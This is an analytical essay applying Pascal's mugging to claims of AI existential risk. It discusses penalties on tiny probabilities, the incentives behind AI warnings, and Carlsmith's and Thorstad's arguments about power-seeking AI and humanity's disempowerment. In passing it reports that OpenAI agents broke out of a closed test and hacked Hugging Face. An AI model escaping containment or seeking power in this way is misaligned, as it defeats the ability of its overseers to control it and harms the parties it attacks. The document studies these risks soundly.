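The leverage penalty is the rule that, before we look at any evidence about our own position, we should give ourselves the same chance of being a decider as anybody else, which is about 1/X. Multiplying that by X lives gives about one expected life, whether X is a thousand or 3^^^^3, so the mugger no longer gains anything by naming a bigger number. The penalty also has a justification that doesn't depend on Pascal's wish to keep his wallet, unlike the formula that Hiller and Hasan's Pascal makes up.

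However, one expected life for five dollars is an excellent bargain. Yudkowsky imagines a listener asking the mugger to save one five-hundredth as many people for a penny. The smaller claim is 500 times as probable, so the penny also buys one expected life. The leverage penalty alone doesn't justify refusing Balfour's stranger in the pub either. With 10^16 future lives at stake, it gives a prior of about one in 10^16, only a tenth of the credence Pascal accepted, so Pascal would still be getting about one expected life for £2. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the complexity penalty. The more complex a story is, the further its expected value falls below one life.

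The counting argument is about people, but Bostrom's mugger offers to extend Pascal's own life. Pascal could apply the same argument to days, since very few of 10^18 days can be ones on which all the others depend.

### A hole in the sky

The penalty can be so severe that no evidence overcomes it. In Yudkowsky's story, a mugger offers to save a googolplex people for five dollars, and his listener refuses because the prior probability is one in a googolplex. The listener still refuses after the mugger's clothes turn into black robes full of tiny galaxies, a gap edged with blue fire opens in the sky, and people in the next street scream.

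He says he would need about a googol bits of evidence, where each bit doubles the odds. He estimates that the later stages of his brain receive about a megabit of visual information a second, which comes to roughly 3 × 10^15 bits in a century. His neurons are also more likely to rearrange themselves by chance and fake the whole experience than he is to be in a position to save a googolplex people. He can't believe that the mugger will keep his promise, although he can believe that the mugger runs the universe. Yudkowsky calls this person a Pascal's Muggle, after the people without magic in the Harry Potter books. The physicist who rejects his colleague's well-supported equations for dark energy is another Pascal's Muggle.

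Yudkowsky then noticed a partial repair. Suppose the portal is a billion times as probable if the mugger is honest as if he isn't. The listener multiplies his prior of 1/X by a billion, and then by the X lives at stake:

(10^9 / X) × X = 10^9 expected lives

He should therefore pay. He would also pay if the mugger had named a larger number, because only the strength of the evidence now affects the result. It seems about right that he would give five dollars to a mugger who tears open the sky and nothing to one who offers only his word.

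Yudkowsky is still uneasy about someone who hands over money while claiming to be almost infinitely sure that it will do no good. He says that in the listener's place he would conclude that his prior had been wrong, because people with accurate priors should practically never see evidence of ten billion to one in favour of something they had given one chance in 10^100. He concedes that this response is not logically coherent, but defends it by arguing that nobody has the computing power to work out all the consequences of their beliefs in advance. The mugger does have to produce the portal. If it were enough to ask people to imagine it and report how they would react, the mugger could raise their credence with words alone. Yudkowsky keeps the combined penalty because he knows of no better candidate, but he calls the problem wide open.

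### Being early in a huge future

The same penalty seems to apply to the claim that people alive today could decide the fate of the galaxies. Yudkowsky supposes that our descendants could live about 10^80 centuries in total. He takes this figure from the number of atoms within reach and doesn't claim to have calculated it. About 10^11 humans have lived so far, for at most a century or so each. If their decisions settle what happens to everyone after them, they account for about 10^11 of the 10^80 centuries, which gives a prior of about 10^-69. Allowing for up to ten decisive occasions in each life's fate raises the prior to about 10^-68.

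This prior is tiny, but it is far larger than one in a googolplex. Since 2^226 is about 10^68, 226 bits of evidence would raise it to roughly even odds.

Yudkowsky thinks ordinary experience supplies the evidence needed to overcome the low prior probability of having vast influence. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more probable our experiences are if we are early humans than if we are somebody else. If only 10^11 of the 10^80 life-centuries belong to people who find themselves in biological bodies on Earth, then looking around a room and consulting our memories rules out nearly all the others, with a likelihood ratio of about 10^69. He adds that it takes much less evidence to show that someone is special among humans than to show that they are human at all. If 10,000 people make major contributions to a project that saves the galaxies, they are one in ten million of the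 humans who have lived so far. That requires only about 23 more bits of evidence, which the experience of donating to such a project can supply.

He is right that humility alone doesn't require us to disbelieve in our own position. But the experience of donating shows only that somebody has donated, not that the project works, so we still need a separate argument for the probability of making a difference. And the 226 bits identify our position on the assumption that the universe is the kind Yudkowsky describes, but they don't establish that assumption.

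One alternative is that we are living in a simulation. If computers run 10^20 simulated copies of experiences like ours for each original, we have only about one chance in 10^20 of being the originals on whom the galaxies depend. Yudkowsky replies that the penalty doesn't oblige anyone to believe this, and that our influence could be large even after adjusting for those odds. Dividing 10^80 by 10^20 still leaves 10^60. This doubt weakens the present-lives version less, because the people around us would presumably share our simulation and could still be helped or harmed.

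Our early position may also be evidence against a vast future. Suppose humanity will either fill the galaxies or die out after another 10^11 lives. A randomly chosen life would be among the first 10^11 with probability 10^-69 in the first case and one half in the second, so our being this early seems to favour extinction overwhelmingly. Philosophers call this the doomsday argument. One reply is that we should start with more credence in universes with more people, which cancels the effect, but that rule is disputed too. Yudkowsky assumes a vast future in his calculation, and says at the end that he worries about what his proposal implies for such puzzles.

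A more familiar worry is self-deception. Many people have believed that the world's fate depended on them, and nearly all were wrong. Yudkowsky thinks it's a mistake to assume that we are deluded too and dismiss every later thought as a further symptom, because then no evidence could change our minds. But other people's failures are still a reason for caution. If one in a million people who believe such a thing is right, we need 20 bits of evidence that the deluded ones didn't have. Test results that other people can reproduce might count, but a feeling of certainty doesn't, because the deluded people had that too.

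The philosopher William MacAskill has argued along similar lines that we are unlikely to be living at the most influential time in history. If humanity lasts another billion years, there will be ten million centuries, and a prior that treats them alike gives ours one chance in ten million of being the most influential. We can easily tell which century we are in, but to conclude that it is the most influential one, we need evidence about what is happening now, such as how close anyone is to building machines that could take control from us.

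The equal prior is questionable because early centuries have an advantage in influence. People in the year 5000 can't prevent an extinction that happened in 2100. The AI argument also doesn't depend on our century being the most influential. If a hundred centuries each carry a serious risk of extinction, people in every one of them have good reason to reduce it.

### Pulling rough estimates back

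Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed adjusting an estimate according to how rough it is. His 2011 GiveWell essay, *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)*, starts from review sites. BeerAdvocate, which ranks beers, in effect gives every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. By that formula, a beer with three five-star reviews scores about 3.97, and a beer with a hundred such reviews scores about 4.88. The average for all beers serves as a prior, and a handful of reviews should hardly move us away from it.

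Karnofsky treats estimates of how much good an action does in the same way. Suppose that past experience gives us a bell-shaped prior for the value of our actions, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that about two thirds of actions fall between −1 and 1. Someone then estimates the value of a particular action at X, with an error whose standard deviation is s. To combine the two, we weight each by the inverse of its variance, which is the square of its standard deviation. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked this out for GiveWell. Because the prior mean is 0, the result is

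adjusted value = X / (1 + s²)

| Estimate (X) | Standard deviation of its error (s) | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9.9 |

The third and fourth rows represent muggings, in which the estimate's error is as large as the estimate itself. The adjusted value is then X/(X² + 1), which is just under 1/X for large X. A mugger who multiplies his promise by ten makes it worth about a tenth as much. Karnofsky uses this against people who say an action is worthwhile even if the estimate has only a 0.01% chance of being right. They would value the action at 0.0001X, which grows with X, but under his formula the value shrinks as X grows.

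This result depends heavily on the assumption that the error grows along with the estimate. If it doesn't, as in the last row, a large estimate survives. The result also depends heavily on the bell-shaped prior, which gives an action less than one chance in 10^23 of being ten standard deviations better than average. Yet the campaign that eradicated smallpox surely did vastly more good than a typical project.

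GiveWell accepts that one can apply the same method to the logarithms of the quantities, which permits much larger successes. Suppose the prior and the error both have a standard deviation of a factor of ten. The adjustment then halves the exponent, so an estimate of a million times the average value becomes a thousand times. But an estimate of 10^52 becomes 10^26, which is still large enough to outweigh everything else. Karnofsky says he trusts his intuitions more than the framework, which seems wise because the choice of prior matters so much.

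One of his examples is the claim that charities trying to prevent human extinction must be the best ones to support, because "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough. A blog post, *error adjusted expected value* (2011), extends the point to futuristic technology. It argues that a rough guess of an X% chance that some new technology will destroy the world should barely move us from our prior, unlike a well-established X% chance of an asteroid strike. But the adjustment pulls a rough estimate towards the prior, and the prior need not be close to zero. Karnofsky admits that he can't say which average to use even for a deworming charity, and the choice is harder for a machine more capable than its makers.

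Critics replied that the adjustment doesn't defeat the case for charities that work on existential risk, and Karnofsky agreed. He thinks it defeats the case for a charity that relies on the size of the stakes and offers no strong argument that its work is effective. He also thinks people who argue from the size of the stakes underrate ordinary good deeds. Helping one person can lead to others being helped, with a small chance of an enormous effect, so the gap between these charities and ordinary ones is narrower than the explicit calculation suggests. If a programme can show how it would lower the risk from AI, and the error in its estimate is small compared to the benefit, it keeps most of its estimated value after the adjustment.

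### Eight billion lives and 10^58

The leverage penalty depends on how many people make the decision as well as on how many it affects. If everybody alive shares a decision about whether everybody alive survives, each person is responsible for one life on average, so the penalty is zero. The table gives the evidence needed to offset the penalty if all eight billion people share the decision. A person who makes it alone needs 33 more bits of evidence in each row.

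| Lives at stake | Bits needed if everyone alive decides |
|---|---|
| 8 billion (alive now) | 0 |
| 10^16 (future lives on Earth) | 20 |
| 10^58 (emulated lives) | 160 |

Thirty-three bits of evidence are easy to get. The leader of a country with nuclear weapons can already affect billions of people, and has ample evidence of holding that job. An official who licenses AI systems can likewise confirm her position by reading her contract. She still has to find out whether licensing would prevent a catastrophe, but the number of people at risk is no reason to think it wouldn't.

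The long-future version of the argument faces a much larger penalty. An advocate who raises the stakes from eight billion lives to 10^58 gains nothing under the penalty until she has evidence that people alive now have that much influence over the future. Experience of living on Earth may supply most of that evidence, as Yudkowsky thinks, but only if the future will be that large and its fate is being decided now. She doesn't have to settle either question if she argues only from the eight billion lives.

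## What the claimant gains and who could repeat the demand

The mugger has a motive to lie, because he gets Pascal's wallet if Pascal believes him. People who warn about AI often stand to gain investment, influence or donations, which is a reason to trust their word less. These incentives also raise the worry that if their story works, other people will tell similar ones.

### How much the mugger's word is worth

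In terms of odds, Pascal should update on the mugger's word like this:

odds after the claim = odds before the claim × likelihood ratio

Suppose again that a real magician would be ten times as likely as a swindler to tell this story, and that Pascal starts from odds of 1 in 10^16. Hearing the story raises the odds to 1 in 10^15. Reaching even odds would take a likelihood ratio of 10^16, or sixteen factors of ten, and the story provides one.

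Ordinary testimony can do much better than this. When a newspaper prints the winning numbers of a lottery in which players pick six numbers out of 49, readers rightly believe the report, even though any particular combination had one chance in about 14 million. If the paper gets the result wrong once in 1,000 draws, and is equally likely to print any of the roughly 14 million wrong combinations, the chance of its printing this one by mistake is about one in 14 billion. If the combination did win, the paper almost certainly prints it. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 14 billion, which raises the odds from about 1 to 14 million to about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the report.

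Now suppose the news comes from a man who is selling a ticket with those six numbers on it. He would announce them as the winners whatever the result of the draw, so the ratio is 1, and the ticket still has one chance in 14 million. This is true even if he is usually honest about other things.

The mugger is in much the same position as the ticket seller, and Pascal also learns little from the size of his claim. In a comment on Yudkowsky's 2007 post, a reader pointed out that even someone who could destroy vast unseen populations would gain by exaggerating his powers and asking for ten dollars instead of five.

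But distrust only keeps Pascal's credence from rising above one in 10^16, and he has already agreed to pay at that credence because the expected-value calculation favors paying.

### Paying one mugger and paying them all

Pascal treats his decision as a one-time choice, but anyone can repeat the mugger's demand. If he accepts the argument once, he has no grounds for refusing the next person who makes it. A comment under *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* considers someone who owns all the money in the world and gives it away $10 at a time, with a one in a quadrillion chance of a reward for each payment. That person would have about a 94% chance of running out of money before anybody delivered. Under the expected-value rule, every one of these payments is still worth making, because a 6% chance of a big enough reward outweighs a 94% chance of losing everything.

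The single sum leaves out the effect of paying on who turns up. Suppose that one in 10^16 of the people who tell this story is a real magician, and that each of them promises 10^18 days. Word gets around that Pascal pays. A thousand times as many swindlers take up the trade, while the number of magicians stays the same, so only one claimant in 10^19 is now genuine. Each payment is then worth

(10^18 × 1/10^19) − 1 = −0.9

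and Pascal's willingness to pay has ruined the odds that justified it. A magician could restore the bargain by promising 10^22 days, but so could every swindler.

One remedy is to choose a policy in advance. The same forum post recommends ignoring all blackmail, such as the threat by Yudkowsky's mugger to kill people, and accepting only trades that benefit both sides. Someone who knows that Pascal has this policy gains nothing by threatening him. The policy doesn't stop Bostrom's mugger, because he offers a trade that would benefit both of them if he were honest. Pascal could refuse all such offers too, but then he would refuse the honest ones.

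A more useful policy is to act only on claims that would be hard to make if they were false. A commenter on the post applied this to cryonics companies, which freeze people's bodies in the hope that someone will revive them later. Anyone can make a very large promise, but few can point, as such a company can, to other customers who trust it, some demonstrable scientific feasibility, and at least one life insurer that takes it seriously.

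Anybody can also claim that a technology will end the world, and a government that paid for every such warning would soon receive many more. It would receive far fewer if it listened only to people warning about their own products. As Brennan points out in Thing of Things, engineers working on electric aircraft, sodium-ion batteries or malaria vaccines don't say that their work might kill everyone. The engineers who do say so build nuclear bombs or modify organisms, and hardly anybody thinks that governments should leave those fields alone. Brennan doesn't simply adopt the AI developers' estimates of the risk, and puts it at about 1% when pressed.

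Battery engineers don't warn that their products might kill everyone, which is some evidence that people don't say such things for no reason. The evidence would be stronger if battery makers and AI makers had the same incentives. AI makers can make a program sound very good by saying it might outwit all of humanity, whereas a battery maker would have no such reason to say a battery might kill everyone, since that would only make it sound defective.

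### Who gains if people are afraid

The companies that develop AI may gain from warnings of catastrophe. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that a technology powerful enough to destroy humanity also seems to deserve a massive share of society's resources. Investors don't seem to mind the warnings, and Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, calls the prospect of an apocalypse "surprisingly bullish". When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, buyers pushed them 17% above the offer price, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026).

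The share price doesn't show whether the warnings attracted those buyers, or whether they bought in spite of the warnings or paid no attention to them. As The Business Times observes, investors will enjoy their profits if the fears are overblown, and nothing will matter if the fears are right. An investor who cares only about money can therefore ignore extinction, however probable it is, because no portfolio does well if it happens.

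Fear of extinction may also help AI companies influence lawmakers. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) says that politicians in 2023 were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and other harms that AI was already causing. He argues that talk of extinction made these harms seem small and let companies present themselves as the only ones able to control the systems they had built. That September, the president of the European Commission repeated the companies' warning and praised the voluntary rules they had designed. A few months later, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. This sequence fits his account but doesn't show that the warnings led to her push, and he doubts that executives planned the strategy at a secret meeting.

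A reputation for caution also helps Anthropic recruit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, writes that many of the thousands of people the company has recruited joined because of its responsible practices. He offers this as proof that safety can spread through competition.

Groups that campaign against the risk have interests too. They rely on donations, and donors who came to think the danger was small would presumably give to something else. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, treats Anthropic, its early backers and the safety groups they fund as parts of one campaign for rules that would hurt Anthropic's competitors. He is right that shared funding deserves scrutiny, but whatever these groups gain from fear, they aren't helping Anthropic sell its product. In the week of the share sale,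 the heads of several prominent safety groups signed a statement accusing Anthropic of exploiting its reputation for safety to advance its commercial and political ambitions. Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, which is hostile to both sides, reports that the signatories want to stop the race that Anthropic is trying to win.

People who play down the danger can have just as much at stake. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, told an interviewer in 2023 that he had never worried about AI. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if governments restricted the training of large models, so his reassurance deserves as much skepticism as a warning from someone who profits from fear.

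### The charge that doom is marketing

The computer scientist Cal Newport makes the charge most forcefully in *Dear AI Companies*. He asks readers to imagine Ford announcing in a glossy report that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this as long as less cautious car makers exist. He thinks AI companies do the same thing, which he calls "doom trolling". He argues that their conduct is monstrous whether or not they believe their products could destroy humanity. If they do, they must stop at once and spend everything they have on stopping the other companies. Otherwise, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

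Newport's dilemma leaves out a developer who believes the danger is real but thinks it would remain if his own company stopped. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes each company as having reason to race whatever the others do, although all might be better off if everyone slowed down. Amodei likewise says stopping would leave the technology to authoritarian states, but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

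This explains how a person could sincerely warn about AI and keep building it, but it doesn't show that he is right to keep building. Newport had already demanded that companies fight to stop their rivals as well as themselves, and it is very convenient for a developer to believe that "somebody worse would do it". So Newport's criticism of the companies' conduct may be correct.

Neither hypocrisy nor dishonesty by AI developers would show that the danger is small. If they believe their own warnings and should stop, their failure to stop is no reason to worry less. If they are lying, their testimony has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning they would be equally likely to give it whether or not the danger was real. We should then return to whatever we would have thought without it.

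The marketing theory also explains some parts of the message better than others. A company that wants to sell AI has a strong reason to say that its systems will be extremely powerful. It has much less reason to add that it doesn't know how to control them, since customers would presumably prefer a powerful product that does what they want. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) imagines Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-10 chance of ending in catastrophe. Most passengers would conclude that something was wrong with the aircraft, and few would think more highly of Boeing's engineering.

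Kayser-Bril notes that tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, and that the nuclear industry always played down the risk of accidents. He takes the contrast with AI companies as a sign that they have found a radically new strategy. We would also expect this contrast if admitting to a catastrophic danger is usually bad for business and the people admitting to it are sincere. His theory is better at explaining why executives would claim that only they can manage the danger than why employees would say that their own company can't.

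After Anthropic employees said this in September 2026, Newport offered a different explanation in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He writes that the companies could drop the most dangerous kind of system with almost no effect on their projected revenue. He guesses that they persist because their developers sincerely hold a mistaken ideology in which superintelligent AI will either heal the world or destroy it.

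That objection is stronger than the accusation of lying, and answering it takes different evidence. How much we can learn from a warning depends on whether the speaker would give it without believing it, and whether he would believe it even if it were false. If he sacrifices something in order to speak, that is evidence that he believes the warning. It is very little evidence that he would not believe it if it were false, because people have made great sacrifices for religions that contradict each other.

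### Warnings that cost the speaker something

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the signatory list that akrolsmir saved on 28 July has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). By the following day more than 1,200 people had signed, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

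Most of the signatories probably risked little by signing. Their letter, reprinted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that progress may outrun people's ability to understand or control AI, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow down. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI publicly agreed that the world may one day need to pace the technology, so its employees were hardly defying it by signing. Some people signed anonymously, which suggests they expected signing to harm them, but anonymity also protected them from that harm. The letter is good evidence that the worry is common inside the companies, but weak evidence of how strongly the signatories hold it.

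Jacob Coxon gave up more when he resigned from Anthropic that September, after four months there and two months before his shares would have vested. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, and he also said he was leaving the industry, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Earlier insiders had also left and issued warnings, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton in 2023, but Axios notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had presumably collected their shares first.

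Suppose that one in 50 researchers who fear extinction would give up unvested shares to say so publicly, and that only one in 5,000 who don't fear it would give them up to make the same claim. Coxon's resignation would then be 100 times as likely if he means what he says, which makes it strong evidence that he does. These numbers are invented, and Coxon's interests are more complicated than the example. He still owns shares in OpenAI, which might rise if people came to believe that AI is immensely powerful, or fall if his warning led to restrictions. His post also drew more than 115 million views, and some people would give up a lot of money for an audience that large. Wilcox adds that a communications firm was seeking interviews for Coxon, though later publicity doesn't restore the shares he gave up.

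The resignation also tells us less than it would if we had picked Coxon at random. The companies employ thousands of people, and those who think the danger is negligible have no reason to resign over it or write a post about it, so we hear from the frightened ones. But colleagues who stayed backed him up. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic working on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for making a superintelligent system safe. Samuel Marks said that senior employees tend to be more worried than junior ones. That could be because they know more, though they may also have more invested in the idea that their work matters enormously.

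In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, the company's head, calls on developers to improve their models more slowly and acknowledges that his earlier warnings led to accusations of hype. The only step he commits to taking alone is giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The slowdown itself depends on coordination, and he says that a coordinated one need not sacrifice commercial advantage, so his call may be less against his interest than it seems.

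Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate progress at the frontier. If everyone slows down together, the companies in front stay in front, so the proposal might hurt Anthropic less than its rivals. Alberto mentions that some readers took Amodei's essay for a marketing ploy before the sale of shares, although he prefers to take Amodei at his word. In his second essay, Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Amodei is an interested party, so this claim needs outside confirmation. He also reports that the evaluators have started work, and their access could eventually provide some.

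### Changing the motives

We can remove the mugger's motive without changing the rest of the story. He now asks Pascal to throw the wallet into the river, where nobody will ever find it, and promises the same 10^18 days. He no longer has a financial reason to lie, so his promise deserves somewhat more weight, but he may be deluded, joking or testing Pascal's reaction. If the odds are still one in 10^16 after allowing for all this, Pascal would be foolish to throw away the wallet. Removing the motive solves most of the exploitation problem, because few people would bother to repeat a lie that earns them nothing, but the tiny-probability problem remains.

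A speaker with the same motive could also promise a benefit instead of warning of a catastrophe. Suppose the head of an AI company asks investors for billions of dollars and promises them a world without disease or poverty. Companies do something similar. In his September essay, Amodei says that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and create a world of abundance. The investor's position is in some ways much closer to Pascal's than that of a citizen who hears a warning, because the speaker offers the investor a vast reward, says he will deliver it himself, and takes the investor's money.

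Sensible investors look at the company's sales and costs and ask whether they would make a profit if utopia never came, rather than dismissing the promise as a mugging or taking it on trust. People who dismiss the warnings because AI companies profit from them should discount the promises by at least as much, since both depend on the claim that AI will become extraordinarily capable. After discounting both, they still have to judge how capable AI will become, using evidence other than the companies' word.

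The same applies to the incident that Amodei gives as one of his two reasons for slowing down. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a closed test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei benefits if people think his chief rival is reckless, so we should be wary if we had only his account. But OpenAI disclosed the attack even though it was embarrassing, and the research organisation METR investigated independently. The mugger has no comparable evidence to offer, and Pascal could not check whether the Seventh Dimension exists even if the mugger had no interest in money.

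## Whether the claim states steps that can be checked

Bostrom's mugger says he has magical powers but doesn't explain how they work, so Pascal can't ask which step is most likely to fail or find out whether anyone has tried the process before. A warning about AI can also leave out the steps. But some people have written the argument as a series of claims, so a reader who rejects the conclusion can say which claim is false and why.

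### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070. They concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research and military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from having power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. He defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be, such as extinction.

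Each probability in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility: people can build APS systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: they have strong reasons to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
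| Power-seeking: some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%, and Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't quite fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

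He gives reasons for each number. He doubts the incentives premise a little because companies might get what they want from collections of specialised systems that don't plan. On alignment, he worries that developers select systems for performance without directly controlling their aims. But he also expects ordinary testing to expose many dangerous systems before release. On disempowerment, he notes that a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, and that people might respond in time to prevent anything worse.

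A reader can check all of this without trusting Carlsmith. He has since joined Anthropic, as he announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, and anyone who thinks this gives him a reason to exaggerate can substitute other numbers and multiply again.

The investor Marc Andreessen argues, as *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs him, that claims that AI will destroy humanity are unfalsifiable and therefore religious speculation, not science. He also finds them contradictory, because they describe a machine that is capable enough to destroy the world yet follows its rules blindly. The charge of unfalsifiability fits the mugger better than Carlsmith, who chose 2070 so that he and many of his readers could expect to see his claims confirmed or refuted. The charge of contradiction confuses having a bad goal with failing to understand a good one. Carlsmith gives the example of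 a system programmed to lose at chess, which would get better at losing if it became more intelligent, but wouldn't start trying to win.

### The gap that Thorstad finds

Five years later, Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, still treats Carlsmith's six premises as a leading statement of the argument. The premise that people will have incentives to build agents that plan and carry out tasks has since become easier to believe, because companies now run large numbers of them, including the ones that hacked Hugging Face.

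Thorstad criticizes the premises about alignment difficulty and power-seeking, which people usually defend by appeal to instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will all seek it. He accepts that power is useful, but says this doesn't show how far an agent would go to get it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The AI argument requires systems that care so little about people that they would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to gain power. Misalignment alone isn't enough, since a system that set slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous.

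Developers sometimes produce systems with the wrong goals. Researchers trained one agent to open chests with keys, and when they put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected the keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that many such examples involve very simple systems, and that language models understand what people want much better. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

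This reduces the old worry that a machine would carry out a crude instruction literally, but it is much weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do, since a system may be able to explain why an action is wrong and take it anyway. Thorstad himself notes that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would be unlikely to tell us its plans.

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize instrumental convergence mathematically. They consider an agent that moves between states, each with a reward. The agent can enter a room, where it can move among several states, or shut down, which puts it in a single state it can never leave. Across all possible arrangements of the rewards among the states, at least as many favour entering the room as favour shutting down.

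Thorstad responds by replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can't leave Dreamland either, but if the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that agents will tend to prefer it to the room. If real agents do prefer it, developers can make them safe by telling them about Dreamland. Otherwise, we can learn little about what a real agent will do by counting states.

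He is right that neither the informal argument nor the theorem shows that AI systems will seek power on a catastrophic scale. But the lack of a proof is a reason to be uncertain, and uncertainty alone is far from enough to justify a probability as low as the one Pascal gave the mugger.

### How low a sceptic would have to go

For six equal probabilities to multiply to Pascal's one in 10^16, each would have to be

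(10^-16)^(1/6) ≈ 0.0022

or about 0.2%. A sceptic would need to be 99.8% sure that nobody can build APS systems at a feasible cost by 2070. If they can, the sceptic would need to be 99.8% sure that they won't have strong reasons to, and so on through all six premises. The alternative is to concentrate the doubt in one place. If we keep Carlsmith's other figures, the probability of the alignment premise has to be less than one in a quadrillion.

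Thorstad is about as sceptical as anyone who has put numbers on these premises. When he reviewed a draft of Carlsmith's report, he gave 75% for possibility, 20% for incentives, 0.1% for alignment difficulty, 30% for power-seeking, 0.5% for disempowerment and 98% for catastrophe. Only the alignment figure is below 0.2%, though the disempowerment figure is close. Multiplied together, his numbers give about one in 4.5 million, which is still two billion times Pascal's credence. If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people alive, the expected toll would be about 1,800 deaths. A government with Thorstad's probabilities would have good reason to fund some research, but little reason to halt AI development.

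In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), Rose Hadshar turned Carlsmith's premises into a similar list of claims and looked at the evidence for them. She concluded that it is hard to be extremely confident either that the risk is large or that there is none. A credence of one in 10^16 would require such extreme confidence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Hadshar's conclusion in its own account of the danger.

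### Two ways to go wrong by multiplying

A detailed story can seem more probable than it is. The vaccine laboratory and its unpaid electricity bill make the stranger's story in Balfour's pub easier to picture, but they also make it less likely, because every detail has to be true. Carlsmith has a similar worry that his own scenario feels like "a very specific way things could go", and he says such visions of the future are generally wrong.

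Splitting the story into steps helps the reader see how much has to happen, but somebody still has to estimate the probability of each step. When Carlsmith puts low and high figures into his six premises, the overall probability ranges from about 1% to about 40%, and he admits that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that nobody can justify an estimate of p(doom) also applies to each of the six figures, and therefore to their product.

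People can also make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* gives an example. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. By the time Trump had passed four of them, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put it at 74%. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver hadn't imagined how strong a candidate Trump would have to be to pass the first four.

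He adds that people who multiply the probabilities of steps often forget that there may be other routes to the same outcome. They also tend to avoid extreme probabilities, even when those are correct. Someone who cautiously gives 90% to each of twenty nearly certain steps will put the chance of all of them happening at only 12%.

Several readers thought Carlsmith had made the risk look too small in this way. One commented under his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that a 5% chance of disaster means 95% confidence that there won't be one, which seemed like a lot. Nate Soares calls the 5% much too low in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland objects to Carlsmith's framing, which asks what has to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. Lifland would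 rather ask what has to go right for humanity to become safe. The choice can make a big difference to the estimate. If safety depended on six things going right, and each had an 80% chance given the ones before it, humanity would have only a 26% chance of becoming safe.

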